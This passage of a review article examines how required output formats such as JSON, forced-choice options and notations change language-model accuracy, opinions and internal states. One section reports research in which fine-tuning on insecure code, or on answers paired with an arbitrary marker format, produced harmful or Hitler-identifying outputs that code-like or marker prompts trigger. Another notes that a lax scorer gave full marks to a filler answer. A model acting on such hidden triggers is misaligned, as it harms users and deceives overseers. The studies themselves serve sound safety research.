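Fan's hypothesis also predicts larger losses for weaker models on harder tasks. A regression over the four models and four of the harder benchmarks supports this prediction. JSON lowered a model's score on a benchmark more when its free-form scores on the other benchmarks were lower (p = 0.004). The p-value is probably too small, because the regression treats one model's results on different benchmarks as independent, and there are only four models.

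Task difficulty does not explain some individual results well. GPT-4o-mini lost 24 points with JSON on a set of object-tracking problems, even though it solved 90% of them in free form. Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate on the hard mathematics in free form, but a required format affected their accuracy by different amounts. Fan attributes this difference to Sonnet having more capacity to spare, and cites response length as evidence. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet's median response was 94 tokens long and Haiku's was 665.

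Sonnet's median response on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, was 4 tokens, too few for any visible reasoning. Sonnet may have memorized some answers or reasoned in a way that the token count leaves out. In either case, a required format would have had little written reasoning to disrupt, which would explain why the answer-only schema didn't hurt Sonnet's performance.

To see whether JSON affects stronger models on harder problems, Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free form to 91.0% in JSON. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. On GPQA, accuracy fell by 4 points, which was also not significant. Pooling the two tests gives p = 0.024, but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the results. Adding 500 even harder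 questions, on which JSON made no difference, raises p to 0.17. With thinking turned on, the AIME loss shrank to 2.3 points.

These figures are consistent with a small loss in strong models, but they don't show that the loss comes from working near the limit of the models' ability. A model that solves 96% of the problems is well above the 90% threshold at which Fan considers structured output safe.

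### Small models that return valid but wrong answers

Ray applies the same idea to models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Besides the calendar requests, Ray gave three such models 1,000 short synthetic problems each, and either asked for a JSON object that held only the answer or enforced it:

| | JSON by request (%) | JSON enforced (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid output | 61.5 | 100.0 |
| Right answer, valid or not | 19.7 | 11.0 |
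| Right answer in valid output | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Wrong answer in valid output | 49.5 | 88.9 |

A program that can read only valid output would receive about as many right answers with enforcement as without it, but far more wrong ones, because enforcement turns responses it would have rejected into ones it accepts. For a calendar or payment system, this may be the most important result in Ray's study.

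The drop in accuracy on two-step arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%, is weaker evidence about capacity. When Ray only asked for JSON, 33.0% of the responses were valid. About 10% of those were right (3.3% of all responses), compared with 43% of the invalid ones. The invalid responses probably did better because many of them included some working, which the answer-only schema forbids.

On the object-tracking problems, 98.7% of responses were already valid when the prompt only requested the format, yet enforcing the format lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 16.5%. As with the calendar requests, the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues implies that the two conditions must have differed in something besides masking.

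With enforcement, SmolLM2, the largest of the three models, rose from about 13% to 18.7%. Ray also tested more schemas on four small models, with 100 problems per model. Accuracy was 26.8% with the answer-only schema, 36.5% with an added field for a short rationale, and 40.7% when the model reasoned first and formatted the answer afterwards. A larger schema should use up more of a model's capacity, so the gain from the rationale field suggests that room to reason mattered more here than the burden of producing JSON.

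Small models can gain a lot from an enforced output format when the task requires little reasoning. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* covers 14 tasks, such as copying details from a receipt into fields. Enforcing the format raised the average share of correct content from 77% to 99% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On the receipt task, two other models went from 0% to 100% because the decoder made them write prices as numbers instead of text.

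Enforcing the schema didn't supply missing content. One task needed two function calls, and the smallest model made only one, which the schema allowed. Another model made both calls but filled the body of an email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." That response got full marks because the scorer checked only that the field was there.

### What a model can compute without written steps

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, prove that a grammar can restrict which problems a model is able to solve at all. The argument runs as follows:

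1. To produce one token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. This amounts to a circuit of fixed depth, however long the input is. Theorists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰.
2. If the grammar allows only a finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no", the model can write only a limited number of tokens. The whole response is then still the output of a fixed-depth circuit.
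3. Most theorists believe that some fairly simple problems lie outside TC⁰. One is deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path from one point to another.
4. If they are right, no model of this kind can solve that problem for networks of every size while it obeys the grammar.

Writing out steps removes the limit, because the model runs again for every token and can build on what it has already written. Banerjee and colleagues show that, for any ordinary computer procedure, some model of this kind can carry it out by writing down each step. A grammar that allows free reasoning before the answer preserves this ability.

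The proof covers only grammars with finitely many possible answers, so it doesn't apply to a JSON schema with an open text field for reasoning. It concerns networks of unlimited size and can't predict accuracy on a particular test. The first result would also hold for a model that chose to answer only "yes" or "no" without a decoder restricting its output, so the limit comes from the missing reasoning steps, not from braces or field names. The second result is only that a suitable model exists, and trained models may not work this way.

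The accompanying experiments are consistent with this interpretation. Nine models had to write formulas for word problems in which letters replaced the numbers. When the models answered without written reasoning, enforcing the grammar changed accuracy by at most 2 points for eight of them and raised it by 5 points for the ninth. The researchers then let the models reason freely and enforced the grammar only between the markers `<<` and `>>`. All nine scored 2 to 10 points higher this way than when they reasoned freely and no grammar was enforced.

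### Where structure improves answers

Some formats improve answers by giving the model a useful procedure. With Fan's JSON prompt, which includes a field for analysing the answer options, Haiku gained 15 points on the law questions of MMLU-Pro but lost 13 on the physics questions. Fan suggests that comparing the options helps with law questions, while physics problems need a continuous derivation. That is plausible, but each figure comes from a single run on 100 questions. Fan also doesn't report a prose control for these questions, so the same instruction in plain text might have helped just as much.

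Nguyen and colleagues used the decoder to force responses to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped on GSM8K and AIME 2026, but it lowered one model's AIME score by 6.6 points.

A format can also help by making a good answer usable. Banerjee and colleagues asked three models to translate 203 reasoning problems into the language of a logic program. The models could reason in comments, which the program's grammar allows. With the grammar enforced throughout, accuracy rose from 32.0% to 39.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 18.7% to 28.1% for a Qwen mathematics model, and far more of both models' translations ran without errors.

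An elaborate schema need not lower accuracy much if it leaves room for reasoning. The schema in *Prove What You Can* (2026) begins every goal, derivation step and verdict with a free-text reasoning field. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of a two-field schema's on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. The tests used recent models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3. The two methods differ in more than the schema, but if the extra fields had greatly reduced accuracy, the results would probably have shown it.

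### Competition for capacity or different reasoning

Fan argues that tracking brackets, quotation marks and field order takes up capacity that the model needs for mathematics. A simpler explanation is that the format changes what the model writes. The model may write fewer steps, run out of tokens, commit to a plan too early or use its words on fields that don't help.

Both explanations predict that demanding formats lower accuracy and that reasoning first helps. They differ on formats that require JSON but don't restrict the reasoning. Fan's light schema, which is one such format, lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by less than a point on problems of which it could solve only about 60%. A model so near its limit should have lost more if JSON syntax used up much capacity. A supporter of the capacity hypothesis could reply that one pair of braces and two fields take up little capacity.

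The best evidence for competition is the 19-point gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores in detailed prose and in heavy JSON, since both prompts call for the same analysis and no response was truncated. But the two prompts probably didn't produce the same reasoning. The JSON prompt requires every field and forbids any text outside the object, while a model can follow the prose prompt loosely. The heavy schema is also a poor fit for competition mathematics, because it requires a number with a unit from every step and many steps in algebra only rearrange an expression. GPT-4o-mini's JSON responses were slightly longer than its free-form ones (852 tokens against 752), but much of that length must have gone to restatements, units and checks.

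Experiments that give a model two tasks at once offer some indirect support for the idea that the tasks compete. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) combined benchmark questions with formatting instructions, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase. Accuracy on single GSM8K problems fell by 3 to 11 points across three models. The study's best-known figure, a fall from 93% to 27% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compares single problems without an instruction to chains of three problems with an instruction. Accuracy was higher on chains of five, at 53.7%, although a growing load should lower it.

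Two experiments, neither involving JSON, gave models a second task. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), models that also had to do arithmetic relied more on what was plausible than on what a sentence said. The effect was weaker when the same arithmetic appeared in the text but the model didn't have to solve it, so longer input alone can't explain it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that a second task reduced the number of items models could count, but cautions that this doesn't show whether the tasks share a resource or interfere in some other way.

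On current evidence, changes in the written reasoning explain more of the results than competition does. They account for Haiku's truncated responses, the collapse under forced function calls and the gain from Ray's rationale field. GPT-4o-mini's 19-point difference is still unexplained.

None of these studies held the reasoning fixed, which would directly test whether formatting takes up capacity. A researcher could give a model the same half-finished derivation twice, once as plain text and once inside a JSON field, and check how often it gets the next step right. If formatting takes up capacity, the model should make more mistakes inside the JSON.

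## Format effects on opinions, values and other answers without a key

A question about tax policy or a favourite colour has no right answer, so accuracy can't show whether a format changed the response. Researchers have to compare the answers directly. In a study by Lee and colleagues, a judge rated essays as worse written when LaTeX was required.

Changing the format often changes the task too. A multiple-choice question with no neutral option makes the model take a side, while an open question lets it decline or qualify its answer.

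### Forced choices and open answers about politics

The Political Compass Test consists of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". The four possible answers run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to force a choice.

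The researchers first gave ten models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, the four options without requiring them to choose one. Neither version of GPT-4 ever chose one, and the model that chose most often, a small Mistral, did so 75.8% of the time. The researchers read 100 of the responses that didn't count as a choice. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. Forcing a choice here changes the task because it removes the answer most of the models would have given.

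A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of format. GPT-3.5 and Mistral responded to each of 62 propositions under ten wordings of the multiple-choice question and ten open prompts, such as a request for a blog post. Both kinds of prompt told the model to take a clear position. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the propositions when it picked an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model shifted in the opposite direction on any proposition.

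Chance would have produced changes in both directions. The pattern looks more like a constant bias, either toward agreeing when the options are listed or toward disagreeing in open text. Such a bias could also explain why the open answers were more right-wing on economics, even if the model's political leaning did not change. If every change is from agreement to disagreement, the political direction of the shift depends on which propositions changed and how the test words them.

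The tasks still differed somewhat, because one prompt asked for a blog post, while the other asked for a multiple-choice answer and warned that the user would lose their job if the model didn't choose.

Later work hasn't settled how much the format matters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, lists conflicting results from earlier studies. In one, survey answers came close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, the models' cultural leanings became stronger without fixed options. A third found fairly consistent answers in both formats. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the forced-choice test because it makes large comparisons practical, but limits its conclusions to positions on that test.

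Small changes in the prompt can also affect open answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models political questions, both as five-point multiple choice and as open questions. Changing the wording, for instance between "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. They also varied the political assumptions built into the questions, and both kinds of change had a significant effect on every model in both formats. But these words carry political meaning, so the reversals aren't evidence about layout or output format.

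### The same letter whatever it stands for

Forced choices can produce answers that don't depend on the question. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which two values conflict and asked them to answer each with a single letter. They posed each dilemma 40 times and swapped the options' labels in half of the runs.

Researchers usually average over both orders of the two answer options to remove any preference for a letter. But a model that always answers B will seem to choose each value half the time, just as a model with balanced views would. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs under each order. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same value 93% of the time.

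Opus mostly gave the same letter under both orders of the options on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on all 18. An indifferent model would do so on about six by chance. These results came from client programs that add their own settings. Calling Opus directly reduced its count to seven, and turning reasoning on reduced it to four. DeepSeek's count also fell to four with reasoning.

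The surrounding software and how much the model could reason changed, while the options and the required single-letter answer stayed the same. Always giving the same letter is an extreme case of constant bias. Such an answer doesn't reflect the two values, so it is no evidence that the format altered how the model weighed them.

A forced choice can preserve the overall pattern that ratings show. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose one of three ways of handling emotions. In a second run, it rated each of the three from 1 to 5. More conscientious characters were less inclined to express genuine feelings in both versions. Ratings change the task a little, since they let the model express degrees of preference. Many individual choices could also still differ, because the comparison concerns correlations across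 characters.

### Moral verdicts and other decisions

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict.

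The researchers also varied the prompts on a sample of 1,200 original and edited posts. The structured prompts differed in, for example, where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict. The verdicts from these prompts agreed in only 67.6% of cases. Rerunning an identical prompt on the full collection changed 4–13% of verdicts, depending on the model, so variation between runs alone probably doesn't explain the 32.4% disagreement.

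The gap between those figures is probably too large, though. The researchers chose the 1,200 posts so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. This probably overrepresents conflicts in which no one is at fault, where verdicts were least stable. A rerun on the same sample would give a fairer baseline.

The structured prompts asked for the same judgment, but asking for the explanation first lets the model reason before it decides. An unstructured prompt changed the task much more. It contained only the post and did not ask for a verdict in a fixed form, so another model sorted the resulting advice into the five categories. All three versions agreed in only 35.7% of cases. Some of that disagreement must come from the sorting, since two people who sorted 100 of the free responses agreed on only 66.1%. They agreed on 88.7% when they only had to decide whether the narrator was at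 fault.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tests whether an emotional story sways the decisions of eight models in nine scenarios, and whether answering in JSON protects them from it. It found no clear sign of either. The story shifted decisions by −0.5 points in JSON and −0.8 points in free text, with 95% intervals of about 3.5 points either way. These figures measure only the story's effect within each format, so the decisions themselves could still have differed between formats. The free-text prompt also asked for an explanation, so the format wasn't the only difference between the prompts.

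### Changing only the requested format

The cleanest test uses one-word answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) used 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree", that each have many equally good answers. The model had to reply with one word only in the plain version and put the word in a one-field object in the JSON version. Neither version left room for reasoning, and no decoder enforced the format in the main experiment.

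JSON made the models' answers more alike. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in plain text and 64% in JSON, while the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

Parikh measured the change across all prompts with surprisal, defined as −log₂ p bits, where p is an answer's probability based on the other models' answers. An answer that half of them give scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter give scores 2. Average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58, which corresponds to a typical probability rising from 29% to 33%. The average change was small, but DeepSeek V3.2's surprisal fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32, which corresponds to a rise from about 16% to 40%. Only six of the 44 models individually showed a significant change, all toward the common answers.

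The other formats had different effects:

| Requested format | Change in average surprisal (bits) | Significant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JSON | −0.22 | yes |
| XML | −0.23 | yes |
| YAML | −0.09 | no |
| CSV | −0.09 | no |
| square brackets | +0.13 | yes |

(The figures leave out models that often failed to produce the format.)

The YAML prompt used the same field name, "word", and the same placeholder as the JSON prompt, so those words can't explain the effect of JSON. Parikh suspects the cause is training for tool use, in which models learn to answer in JSON and XML. This training probably isn't the whole explanation, because "serendipity" also became more common in YAML and CSV. A decoder that enforced the JSON schema reduced surprisal by only another 0.03 bits.

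Parikh also retested the 144 cases from the first runs in which a model kept giving an unusual answer in plain text. Each case was sampled 20 more times in each format to allow for variation between runs. JSON significantly changed the answers in 76 cases (53%). When naming a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra chose mango in all 20 plain-text runs and apple in all 20 JSON runs. When naming a colour, Claude Fable 5 never chose cerulean in plain text but always did in JSON.

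Parikh picked those 144 cases because the answers were unusual, so 53% would be too high an estimate for answers in general. The cases do show that asking for JSON can completely change the answer to the same question when reasoning, parsing and the option to decline play no part.

Format changes also matter when people use a model to label data. In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 on 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or toxic comments. These tasks have reference answers, but people labeling new data usually have none. At least 10% of the 11,000 labels changed when the prompt asked for a particular output format.

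Accuracy often changed little even when many labels changed. GPT-3.5 scored 79.6% with no specified format and 78.5% when asked for JSON. Using JSON mode with the same prompt changed still more labels and lowered accuracy to 73.2%. Among the prompts that asked for a Python list, adding one space at the beginning or end changed more than 500 labels but barely affected GPT-3.5's accuracy.

The classification question stayed the same, but without a required format the models usually wrote longer text around the label, possibly with some reasoning. Salinas and Morstatter set the temperature to zero and don't report a rerun, so some of GPT-3.5's changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

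They also checked whether the labels changed mainly on texts that people find ambiguous, and found no such tendency on toxic comments that at least 100 people had rated. The correlation between human disagreement and variation across output formats was slightly negative for all four models (−0.07 to −0.23). In the study of moral verdicts, however, models were least stable on ambiguous conflicts. A developer therefore can't assume that a format will affect only borderline cases.

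### Formats that resemble the training data

Fine-tuning can tie a format to particular content. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code that the user hadn't asked for. The model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to programming with harmful or extreme content, such as praise for Nazis or dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of such answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked the coding context, which the 2025 paper did with, for example, templates that resembled Python code.

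Dubiński and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the same questions with no system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation) and with one that told the model to write its answer inside a Python string. The table shows the misaligned answers in percent:

| Insecure code in the training data | Model | No system prompt | Python string |
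| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the Python prompt, so the format alone doesn't cause them. The researchers propose that the model can fit its training data either by becoming more misaligned in general or by learning to behave badly when a prompt resembles the insecure-code examples. Mixing in ordinary conversations mostly removes the general misalignment, but the bad behaviour on code-like prompts remains.

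The questions were the same, and the model could still decline to answer or qualify its answer. But the Python prompt also contained the words "COMPLETE CODE HERE", so both its wording and its layout suggested programming.

Another of their experiments used a more arbitrary format. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 questions included an instruction to put the answer between a start marker and an end marker. When they later asked the model its name with the same instruction, it identified as Hitler 31% of the time. Without the instruction, a model trained this way normally identifies as ChatGPT. The markers have nothing to do with Hitler, so the model must have learned the connection from the 90 examples.

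*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) argues that ordinary training can create such connections by accident. Developers combine datasets from many sources. Each dataset is meant to teach a particular behaviour and often has its own formatting, so a model can learn to associate the two. This could also explain why JSON made certain words more likely in Parikh's experiment, though the experiment can't trace the effect to particular training data.

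### The same theory as prose or as labelled instructions

In a randomized study from August 2026, *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian varied the input format when asking GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 to turn five short psychological theories into programs. One version presented each theory in connected sentences of the form "With …, if we …, then …". The other put the same phrases under the labels HOLD FIXED, INTERVENE and REQUIRED DIRECTION. Panossian randomly assigned the two versions to two slots in each of 16 blocks, and the models wrote 320 programs in all.

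The task and the output format, JSON with 11 equations, stayed the same. The change affected wording as well as layout, because the labels add words, and "REQUIRED DIRECTION" sounds more like a command than "then" does.

Panossian predicted that the labels would make the two models' programs for the same theory behave more alike. The first registered hypothesis concerned changes to one input at a time, and the second concerned the combined effect of changing two. If d is the distance between the two models' programs for the same theory, the main measure was

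```
M = 2 × (d_prose − d_labels) / (d_prose + d_labels)
```

A positive M means the labels brought the programs closer together. The plan required an average M of at least 0.15, which corresponds to a distance about 14% smaller. It also required a program to be closer to the other model's program for the same theory than to that model's programs for different theories in at least 80% of comparisons, where chance gives 50%. Both hypotheses had to pass all 27 criteria under two kinds of scoring, one that used the sizes of the programs' responses and one that used only their ranks.

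| Hypothesis | Scoring | M | p | Same-theory share | Criteria passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One input | sizes | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 4 |
| One input | ranks | −0.04 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 3 |
| Two inputs | sizes | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.47 | 6 |
| Two inputs | ranks | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 6 |

Neither hypothesis was supported, so the joint prediction failed too. The first was not supported because the labels had no detectable effect. For the second, M was positive under both kinds of scoring, and the larger result survives a correction for the study's 20 tests. But M corresponds to a distance about 41% smaller when measured by sizes and only 7% smaller by ranks, and the 7% figure is below the required minimum. Panossian couldn't tell which figure was closer to the truth.

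The null results are weak evidence that format doesn't matter. The same-theory share stayed near chance, so the measure barely distinguished programs from different theories and would probably also miss a moderate effect of format on how the models interpreted the theories. For each output, between 68% and 96% of the measured responses were exactly zero, and Panossian included no test with a known effect to show what the method could detect. The labels could also have changed every program without bringing the two models' programs closer together.

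## Whether these results show that format and content share computation

Some of the one-word answers in Parikh's experiment changed when only the required format changed. This does not show that the model handles format and content in the same computation, because the model may work out its answer exactly as before and then add something that depends only on the format.

### How a constant shift flips answers

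Suppose a model answers three yes-or-no questions. Its margin on each is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so it answers "yes" when the margin is positive. A second format adds 1.0 to every margin:

| Question | Margin in format 1 | Margin in format 2 | Answer in format 1 | Answer in format 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.4 | +1.4 | yes | yes |
| 2 | −0.6 | +0.4 | no | yes |
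| 3 | −2.0 | −1.0 | no | no |

The shift is unrelated to the content of the questions, but it flips the second answer because that answer's margin was between −1.0 and 0. A test with many margins this small would produce many flips, so a high flip rate may only reflect the model's uncertainty.

A constant shift can move answers in only one direction between any two options. The shift in the table, for example, can only move answers from "no" to "yes". So if answers move both ways between the same two options more often than they do on a rerun, a constant shift can't be the whole explanation.

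Counting changes between right and wrong answers doesn't test whether format and content share computation, because a constant bias toward one answer can produce changes both ways. In the earlier example of 100 questions, all 20 flips could have gone from "no" to "yes", with "yes" correct for half of them. A bias toward "yes" could also explain Sadrieh's finding that a template can help on some questions and hurt on others, since it would help only where "yes" is right. Röttger and colleagues did look at the direction of the changes, and the reversals they found fit a constant bias.

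If the second format instead adds −0.6, +1.0 and +2.6 to the three margins, the average shift is still 1.0, but the new margins are −0.2, +0.4 and +0.6, and all three answers flip. Subtracting the average shift gives −1.2, −0.6 and −0.4, which restores the second and third answers but not the first. The remaining change is an interaction, meaning that the format's effect depends on the question. The shared-computation hypothesis predicts such an interaction, and a constant bias can't produce one.

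### Calibration as a test

Researchers can estimate a constant bias by giving the model a question without any content. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). Their prompt contained film reviews labelled Positive or Negative, followed by "N/A" where the next review belonged. An unbiased model would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%.

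Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability it received for the empty question. If p is the probability of Positive for a real review, the two scores are:

```
Positive: p / 0.618
Negative: (1 − p) / 0.382
```

The label with the higher score becomes the answer. A review with p = 0.58 gets 0.94 for Positive and 1.10 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. The division subtracts log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, from every review's margin. In the first example above, an empty question would ideally have a margin of 0 in format 1 and +1.0 in format 2, and calibration would then restore all three original answers.

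Zhao and colleagues found that the bias was typically a simple shift of this kind. One prompt made GPT-3 call too many reviews positive, but raising the cut-off for a positive label from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%. The model had distinguished good reviews from bad ones quite well, and the prompt had mostly moved the dividing line. The researchers trace such shifts to a preference for labels that are frequent in the examples, appear near the end of the prompt, or are common words in the training data, none of which depends on the review being classified.

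They also tried 15 prompt formats on the film reviews. Calibration raised the average and the worst accuracy and made accuracy more similar across formats, but differences remained. Some of those formats changed the wording or the label names as well as the layout. Seleznyov and colleagues tested formats that differed only in layout and found that calibration reduced the spread between formats on most of their models but didn't remove it.

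The remaining differences are better evidence for shared computation than the original spread, but only if calibration has removed all of the constant part, which it may not have. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When the filler "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, so the model leans toward "yes." The choice of filler also mattered in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. On film reviews with one solved example, calibration raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1% with "the" and to 79.4% with "the man."

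Averaging over several fillers helps, and Zhao and colleagues used three. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead fills the slot with about a typical text's length of random words from the dataset and averages over several draws. Researchers also have to repeat the estimate for every prompt, because the bias may change with the content and order of the solved examples (*RBCorr*, 2026).

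An interaction between format and content can also occur because the model misreads the prompt. If one question's passage contains colons and the format uses a colon to mark the start of a field, the model may misjudge where that passage ends but read the other questions correctly. A person could make the same mistake even if they processed punctuation and meaning separately.

A more direct test would record the margin for every question in every format, then divide the variation into a part due to the question, a part due to the format and a remainder due to the combination of the two. With probability ranking on an open model, the remainder wouldn't be sampling noise. The test could settle cases like the two-choice task on which LLaMA-2-70B fell from 92% to 4%. If removing a constant bias didn't restore the accuracy, that would mean the layout had changed how the model applied the labels.

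### Recognising the format from internal states

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a state for every token, a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B) that later layers build on. Sclar and colleagues took the last layer's state at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its first token. They did this for 1,000 items in each of ten formats, on 31 tasks.

They then reduced each state to 100 principal components, the directions in which the states vary most, and trained a classifier to identify the format. On new items, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time on every task, compared with 10% for guessing.

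With only the top two components, the classifier tended to do better on tasks with a larger spread. The correlation was 0.42, and 0.56 with five solved examples in the prompt, so separability accounts for about 18% and 31% of the variance in spread between tasks (the squared correlations).

This link doesn't require the format to interfere with content. The last layer's state determines the probabilities of the first token almost directly, so a format that pushes the model toward one label, or toward opening with a phrase such as "The answer is", has to change that state. Either shift can also lower the score, particularly under prefix matching, which Sclar and colleagues used for this comparison. They conclude only that formats can be seen as transformations of the output probabilities, which would include adding a constant bias.

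Clusters in earlier layers would be just as ambiguous. Imagine a state with only two numbers. The first, x, is the model's margin on the question, and the second, y, is 0 in format 1 and 5 in format 2. A classifier that reads y identifies the format every time. Whether any answers change depends on how the later layers use y. The table shows the three margins from before, as they come out in format 2:

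| Final margin | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | +0.4 | −0.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| x + 0.2y | +1.4 | +0.4 | −1.0 | 1 |
| x × (1 − 0.4y) | −0.4 | +0.6 | +2.0 | 3 |

In the top row, the format has its own direction and doesn't affect the content. The middle row shows a constant bias, and the bottom row shows an interaction. The states are identical in all three cases, so clustering them can't distinguish between the cases. The states should contain some information about the format anyway, because a model can't continue a few-shot prompt in the same style without it.

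### Fifteen notations for the same circuits

In *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from such clusters. They wrote the same logic-circuit problems in 15 notations, including plain English, Boolean formulas, nested Lisp expressions and a matrix of connections. The model had to work out how many outputs would change if one input flipped. Qwen3-32B's accuracy ranged from 12.5% to 100% depending on the notation.

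Yang and colleagues averaged the last layer's states over all the tokens in each prompt. The averages formed 15 tight clusters, one per notation. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, was 0.93. Differences between notations accounted for 96.8% of the variance, and differences between problems for the remaining 3.2%. They conclude that the form of the question dominates the model's internal states and limits how well it can use its knowledge.

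Averaging over tokens can produce a figure like this even when content has a strong effect at some tokens. Suppose every prompt has 500 tokens. Changing the notation moves all 500 by 1 unit in the same direction, while changing the problem moves only 10 of them, by 10 units each in the same direction. The averages then differ by 1 unit between notations and by 10 × 10 / 500 = 0.2 units between problems. Variance depends on the squares of these differences, so notation accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.04), or about 96% of it, even though content has ten times the effect of notation at the 10 tokens where the problems differ.

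The study's measurements suggest that the clusters mostly reflect which tokens each notation uses. A matrix of zeros and ones, for example, contains different tokens from an English description. At layer 0, before any processing, a token's state depends only on which token it is, and the notations already account for 97.8% of the variance, with a silhouette score of 0.94. After 64 layers, their share of the variance is slightly lower.

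Every notation has its own cluster, including the Boolean formulas that Qwen always solved, so the clusters can't explain the differences in accuracy either. The researchers also propose an index of how strongly the model's attention concentrates on the logic gates. It was 0.370 for the Boolean formulas and 0.390 for a list of constraints, which Qwen solved 21% of the time.

A simpler explanation is that some notations make the problem harder, just as Roman numerals make multiplication harder for people. The Boolean formulas already express each output in terms of the inputs, which is part of the work. The matrix prompts were nearly eight times as long. The model also wrote more than 1,000 tokens on average in every notation, and a clumsy notation could cause mistakes along the way.

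A better analysis of the same data would first subtract each notation's average state from the state for each problem in that notation. If a problem in Lisp then had nearly the same state as the same problem in English, that would suggest that notation and content occupy separate directions.

### Rewrites compared with changes of meaning

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measured how edits to multiple-choice questions affect the relations between a model's token states. One measure compares how strongly the states vary together between different answer options and within each option. Rewrites that kept the meaning shifted this measure a lot in the last layer, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning.

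Eliasof doesn't conclude from this that form outweighs content inside the model, because the edits that changed the meaning also changed the surface of the text. The distance the states move is also a poor predictor of the answers. When Eliasof replaced an option with a copy of a wrong one, accuracy could fall sharply while that distance barely changed.

A stricter comparison gave the opposite result. It used two edits to questions such as "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?", both of which kept the number of tokens the same. One edit changed "left of" to "right of", which reverses the answer, and the other renamed the two people. Reversing the relation changed the late states more than renaming did, in 30 pairs for Pythia 2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5 7B. Part of this difference is built into the measure, though, because it contrasts the right option with the wrong one and the reversal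 swaps them.

Eliasof also found that the states become much simpler in the middle layers before the options separate again. The layer where this happens didn't change when Eliasof rewrote the template, which could mean that the model represents content independently of format at that stage. But the layer also didn't change when a wrong answer replaced the right one. The measurement therefore can't detect a change of content at that stage, so it can't show that content is separate from format there.

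### Content stored in punctuation

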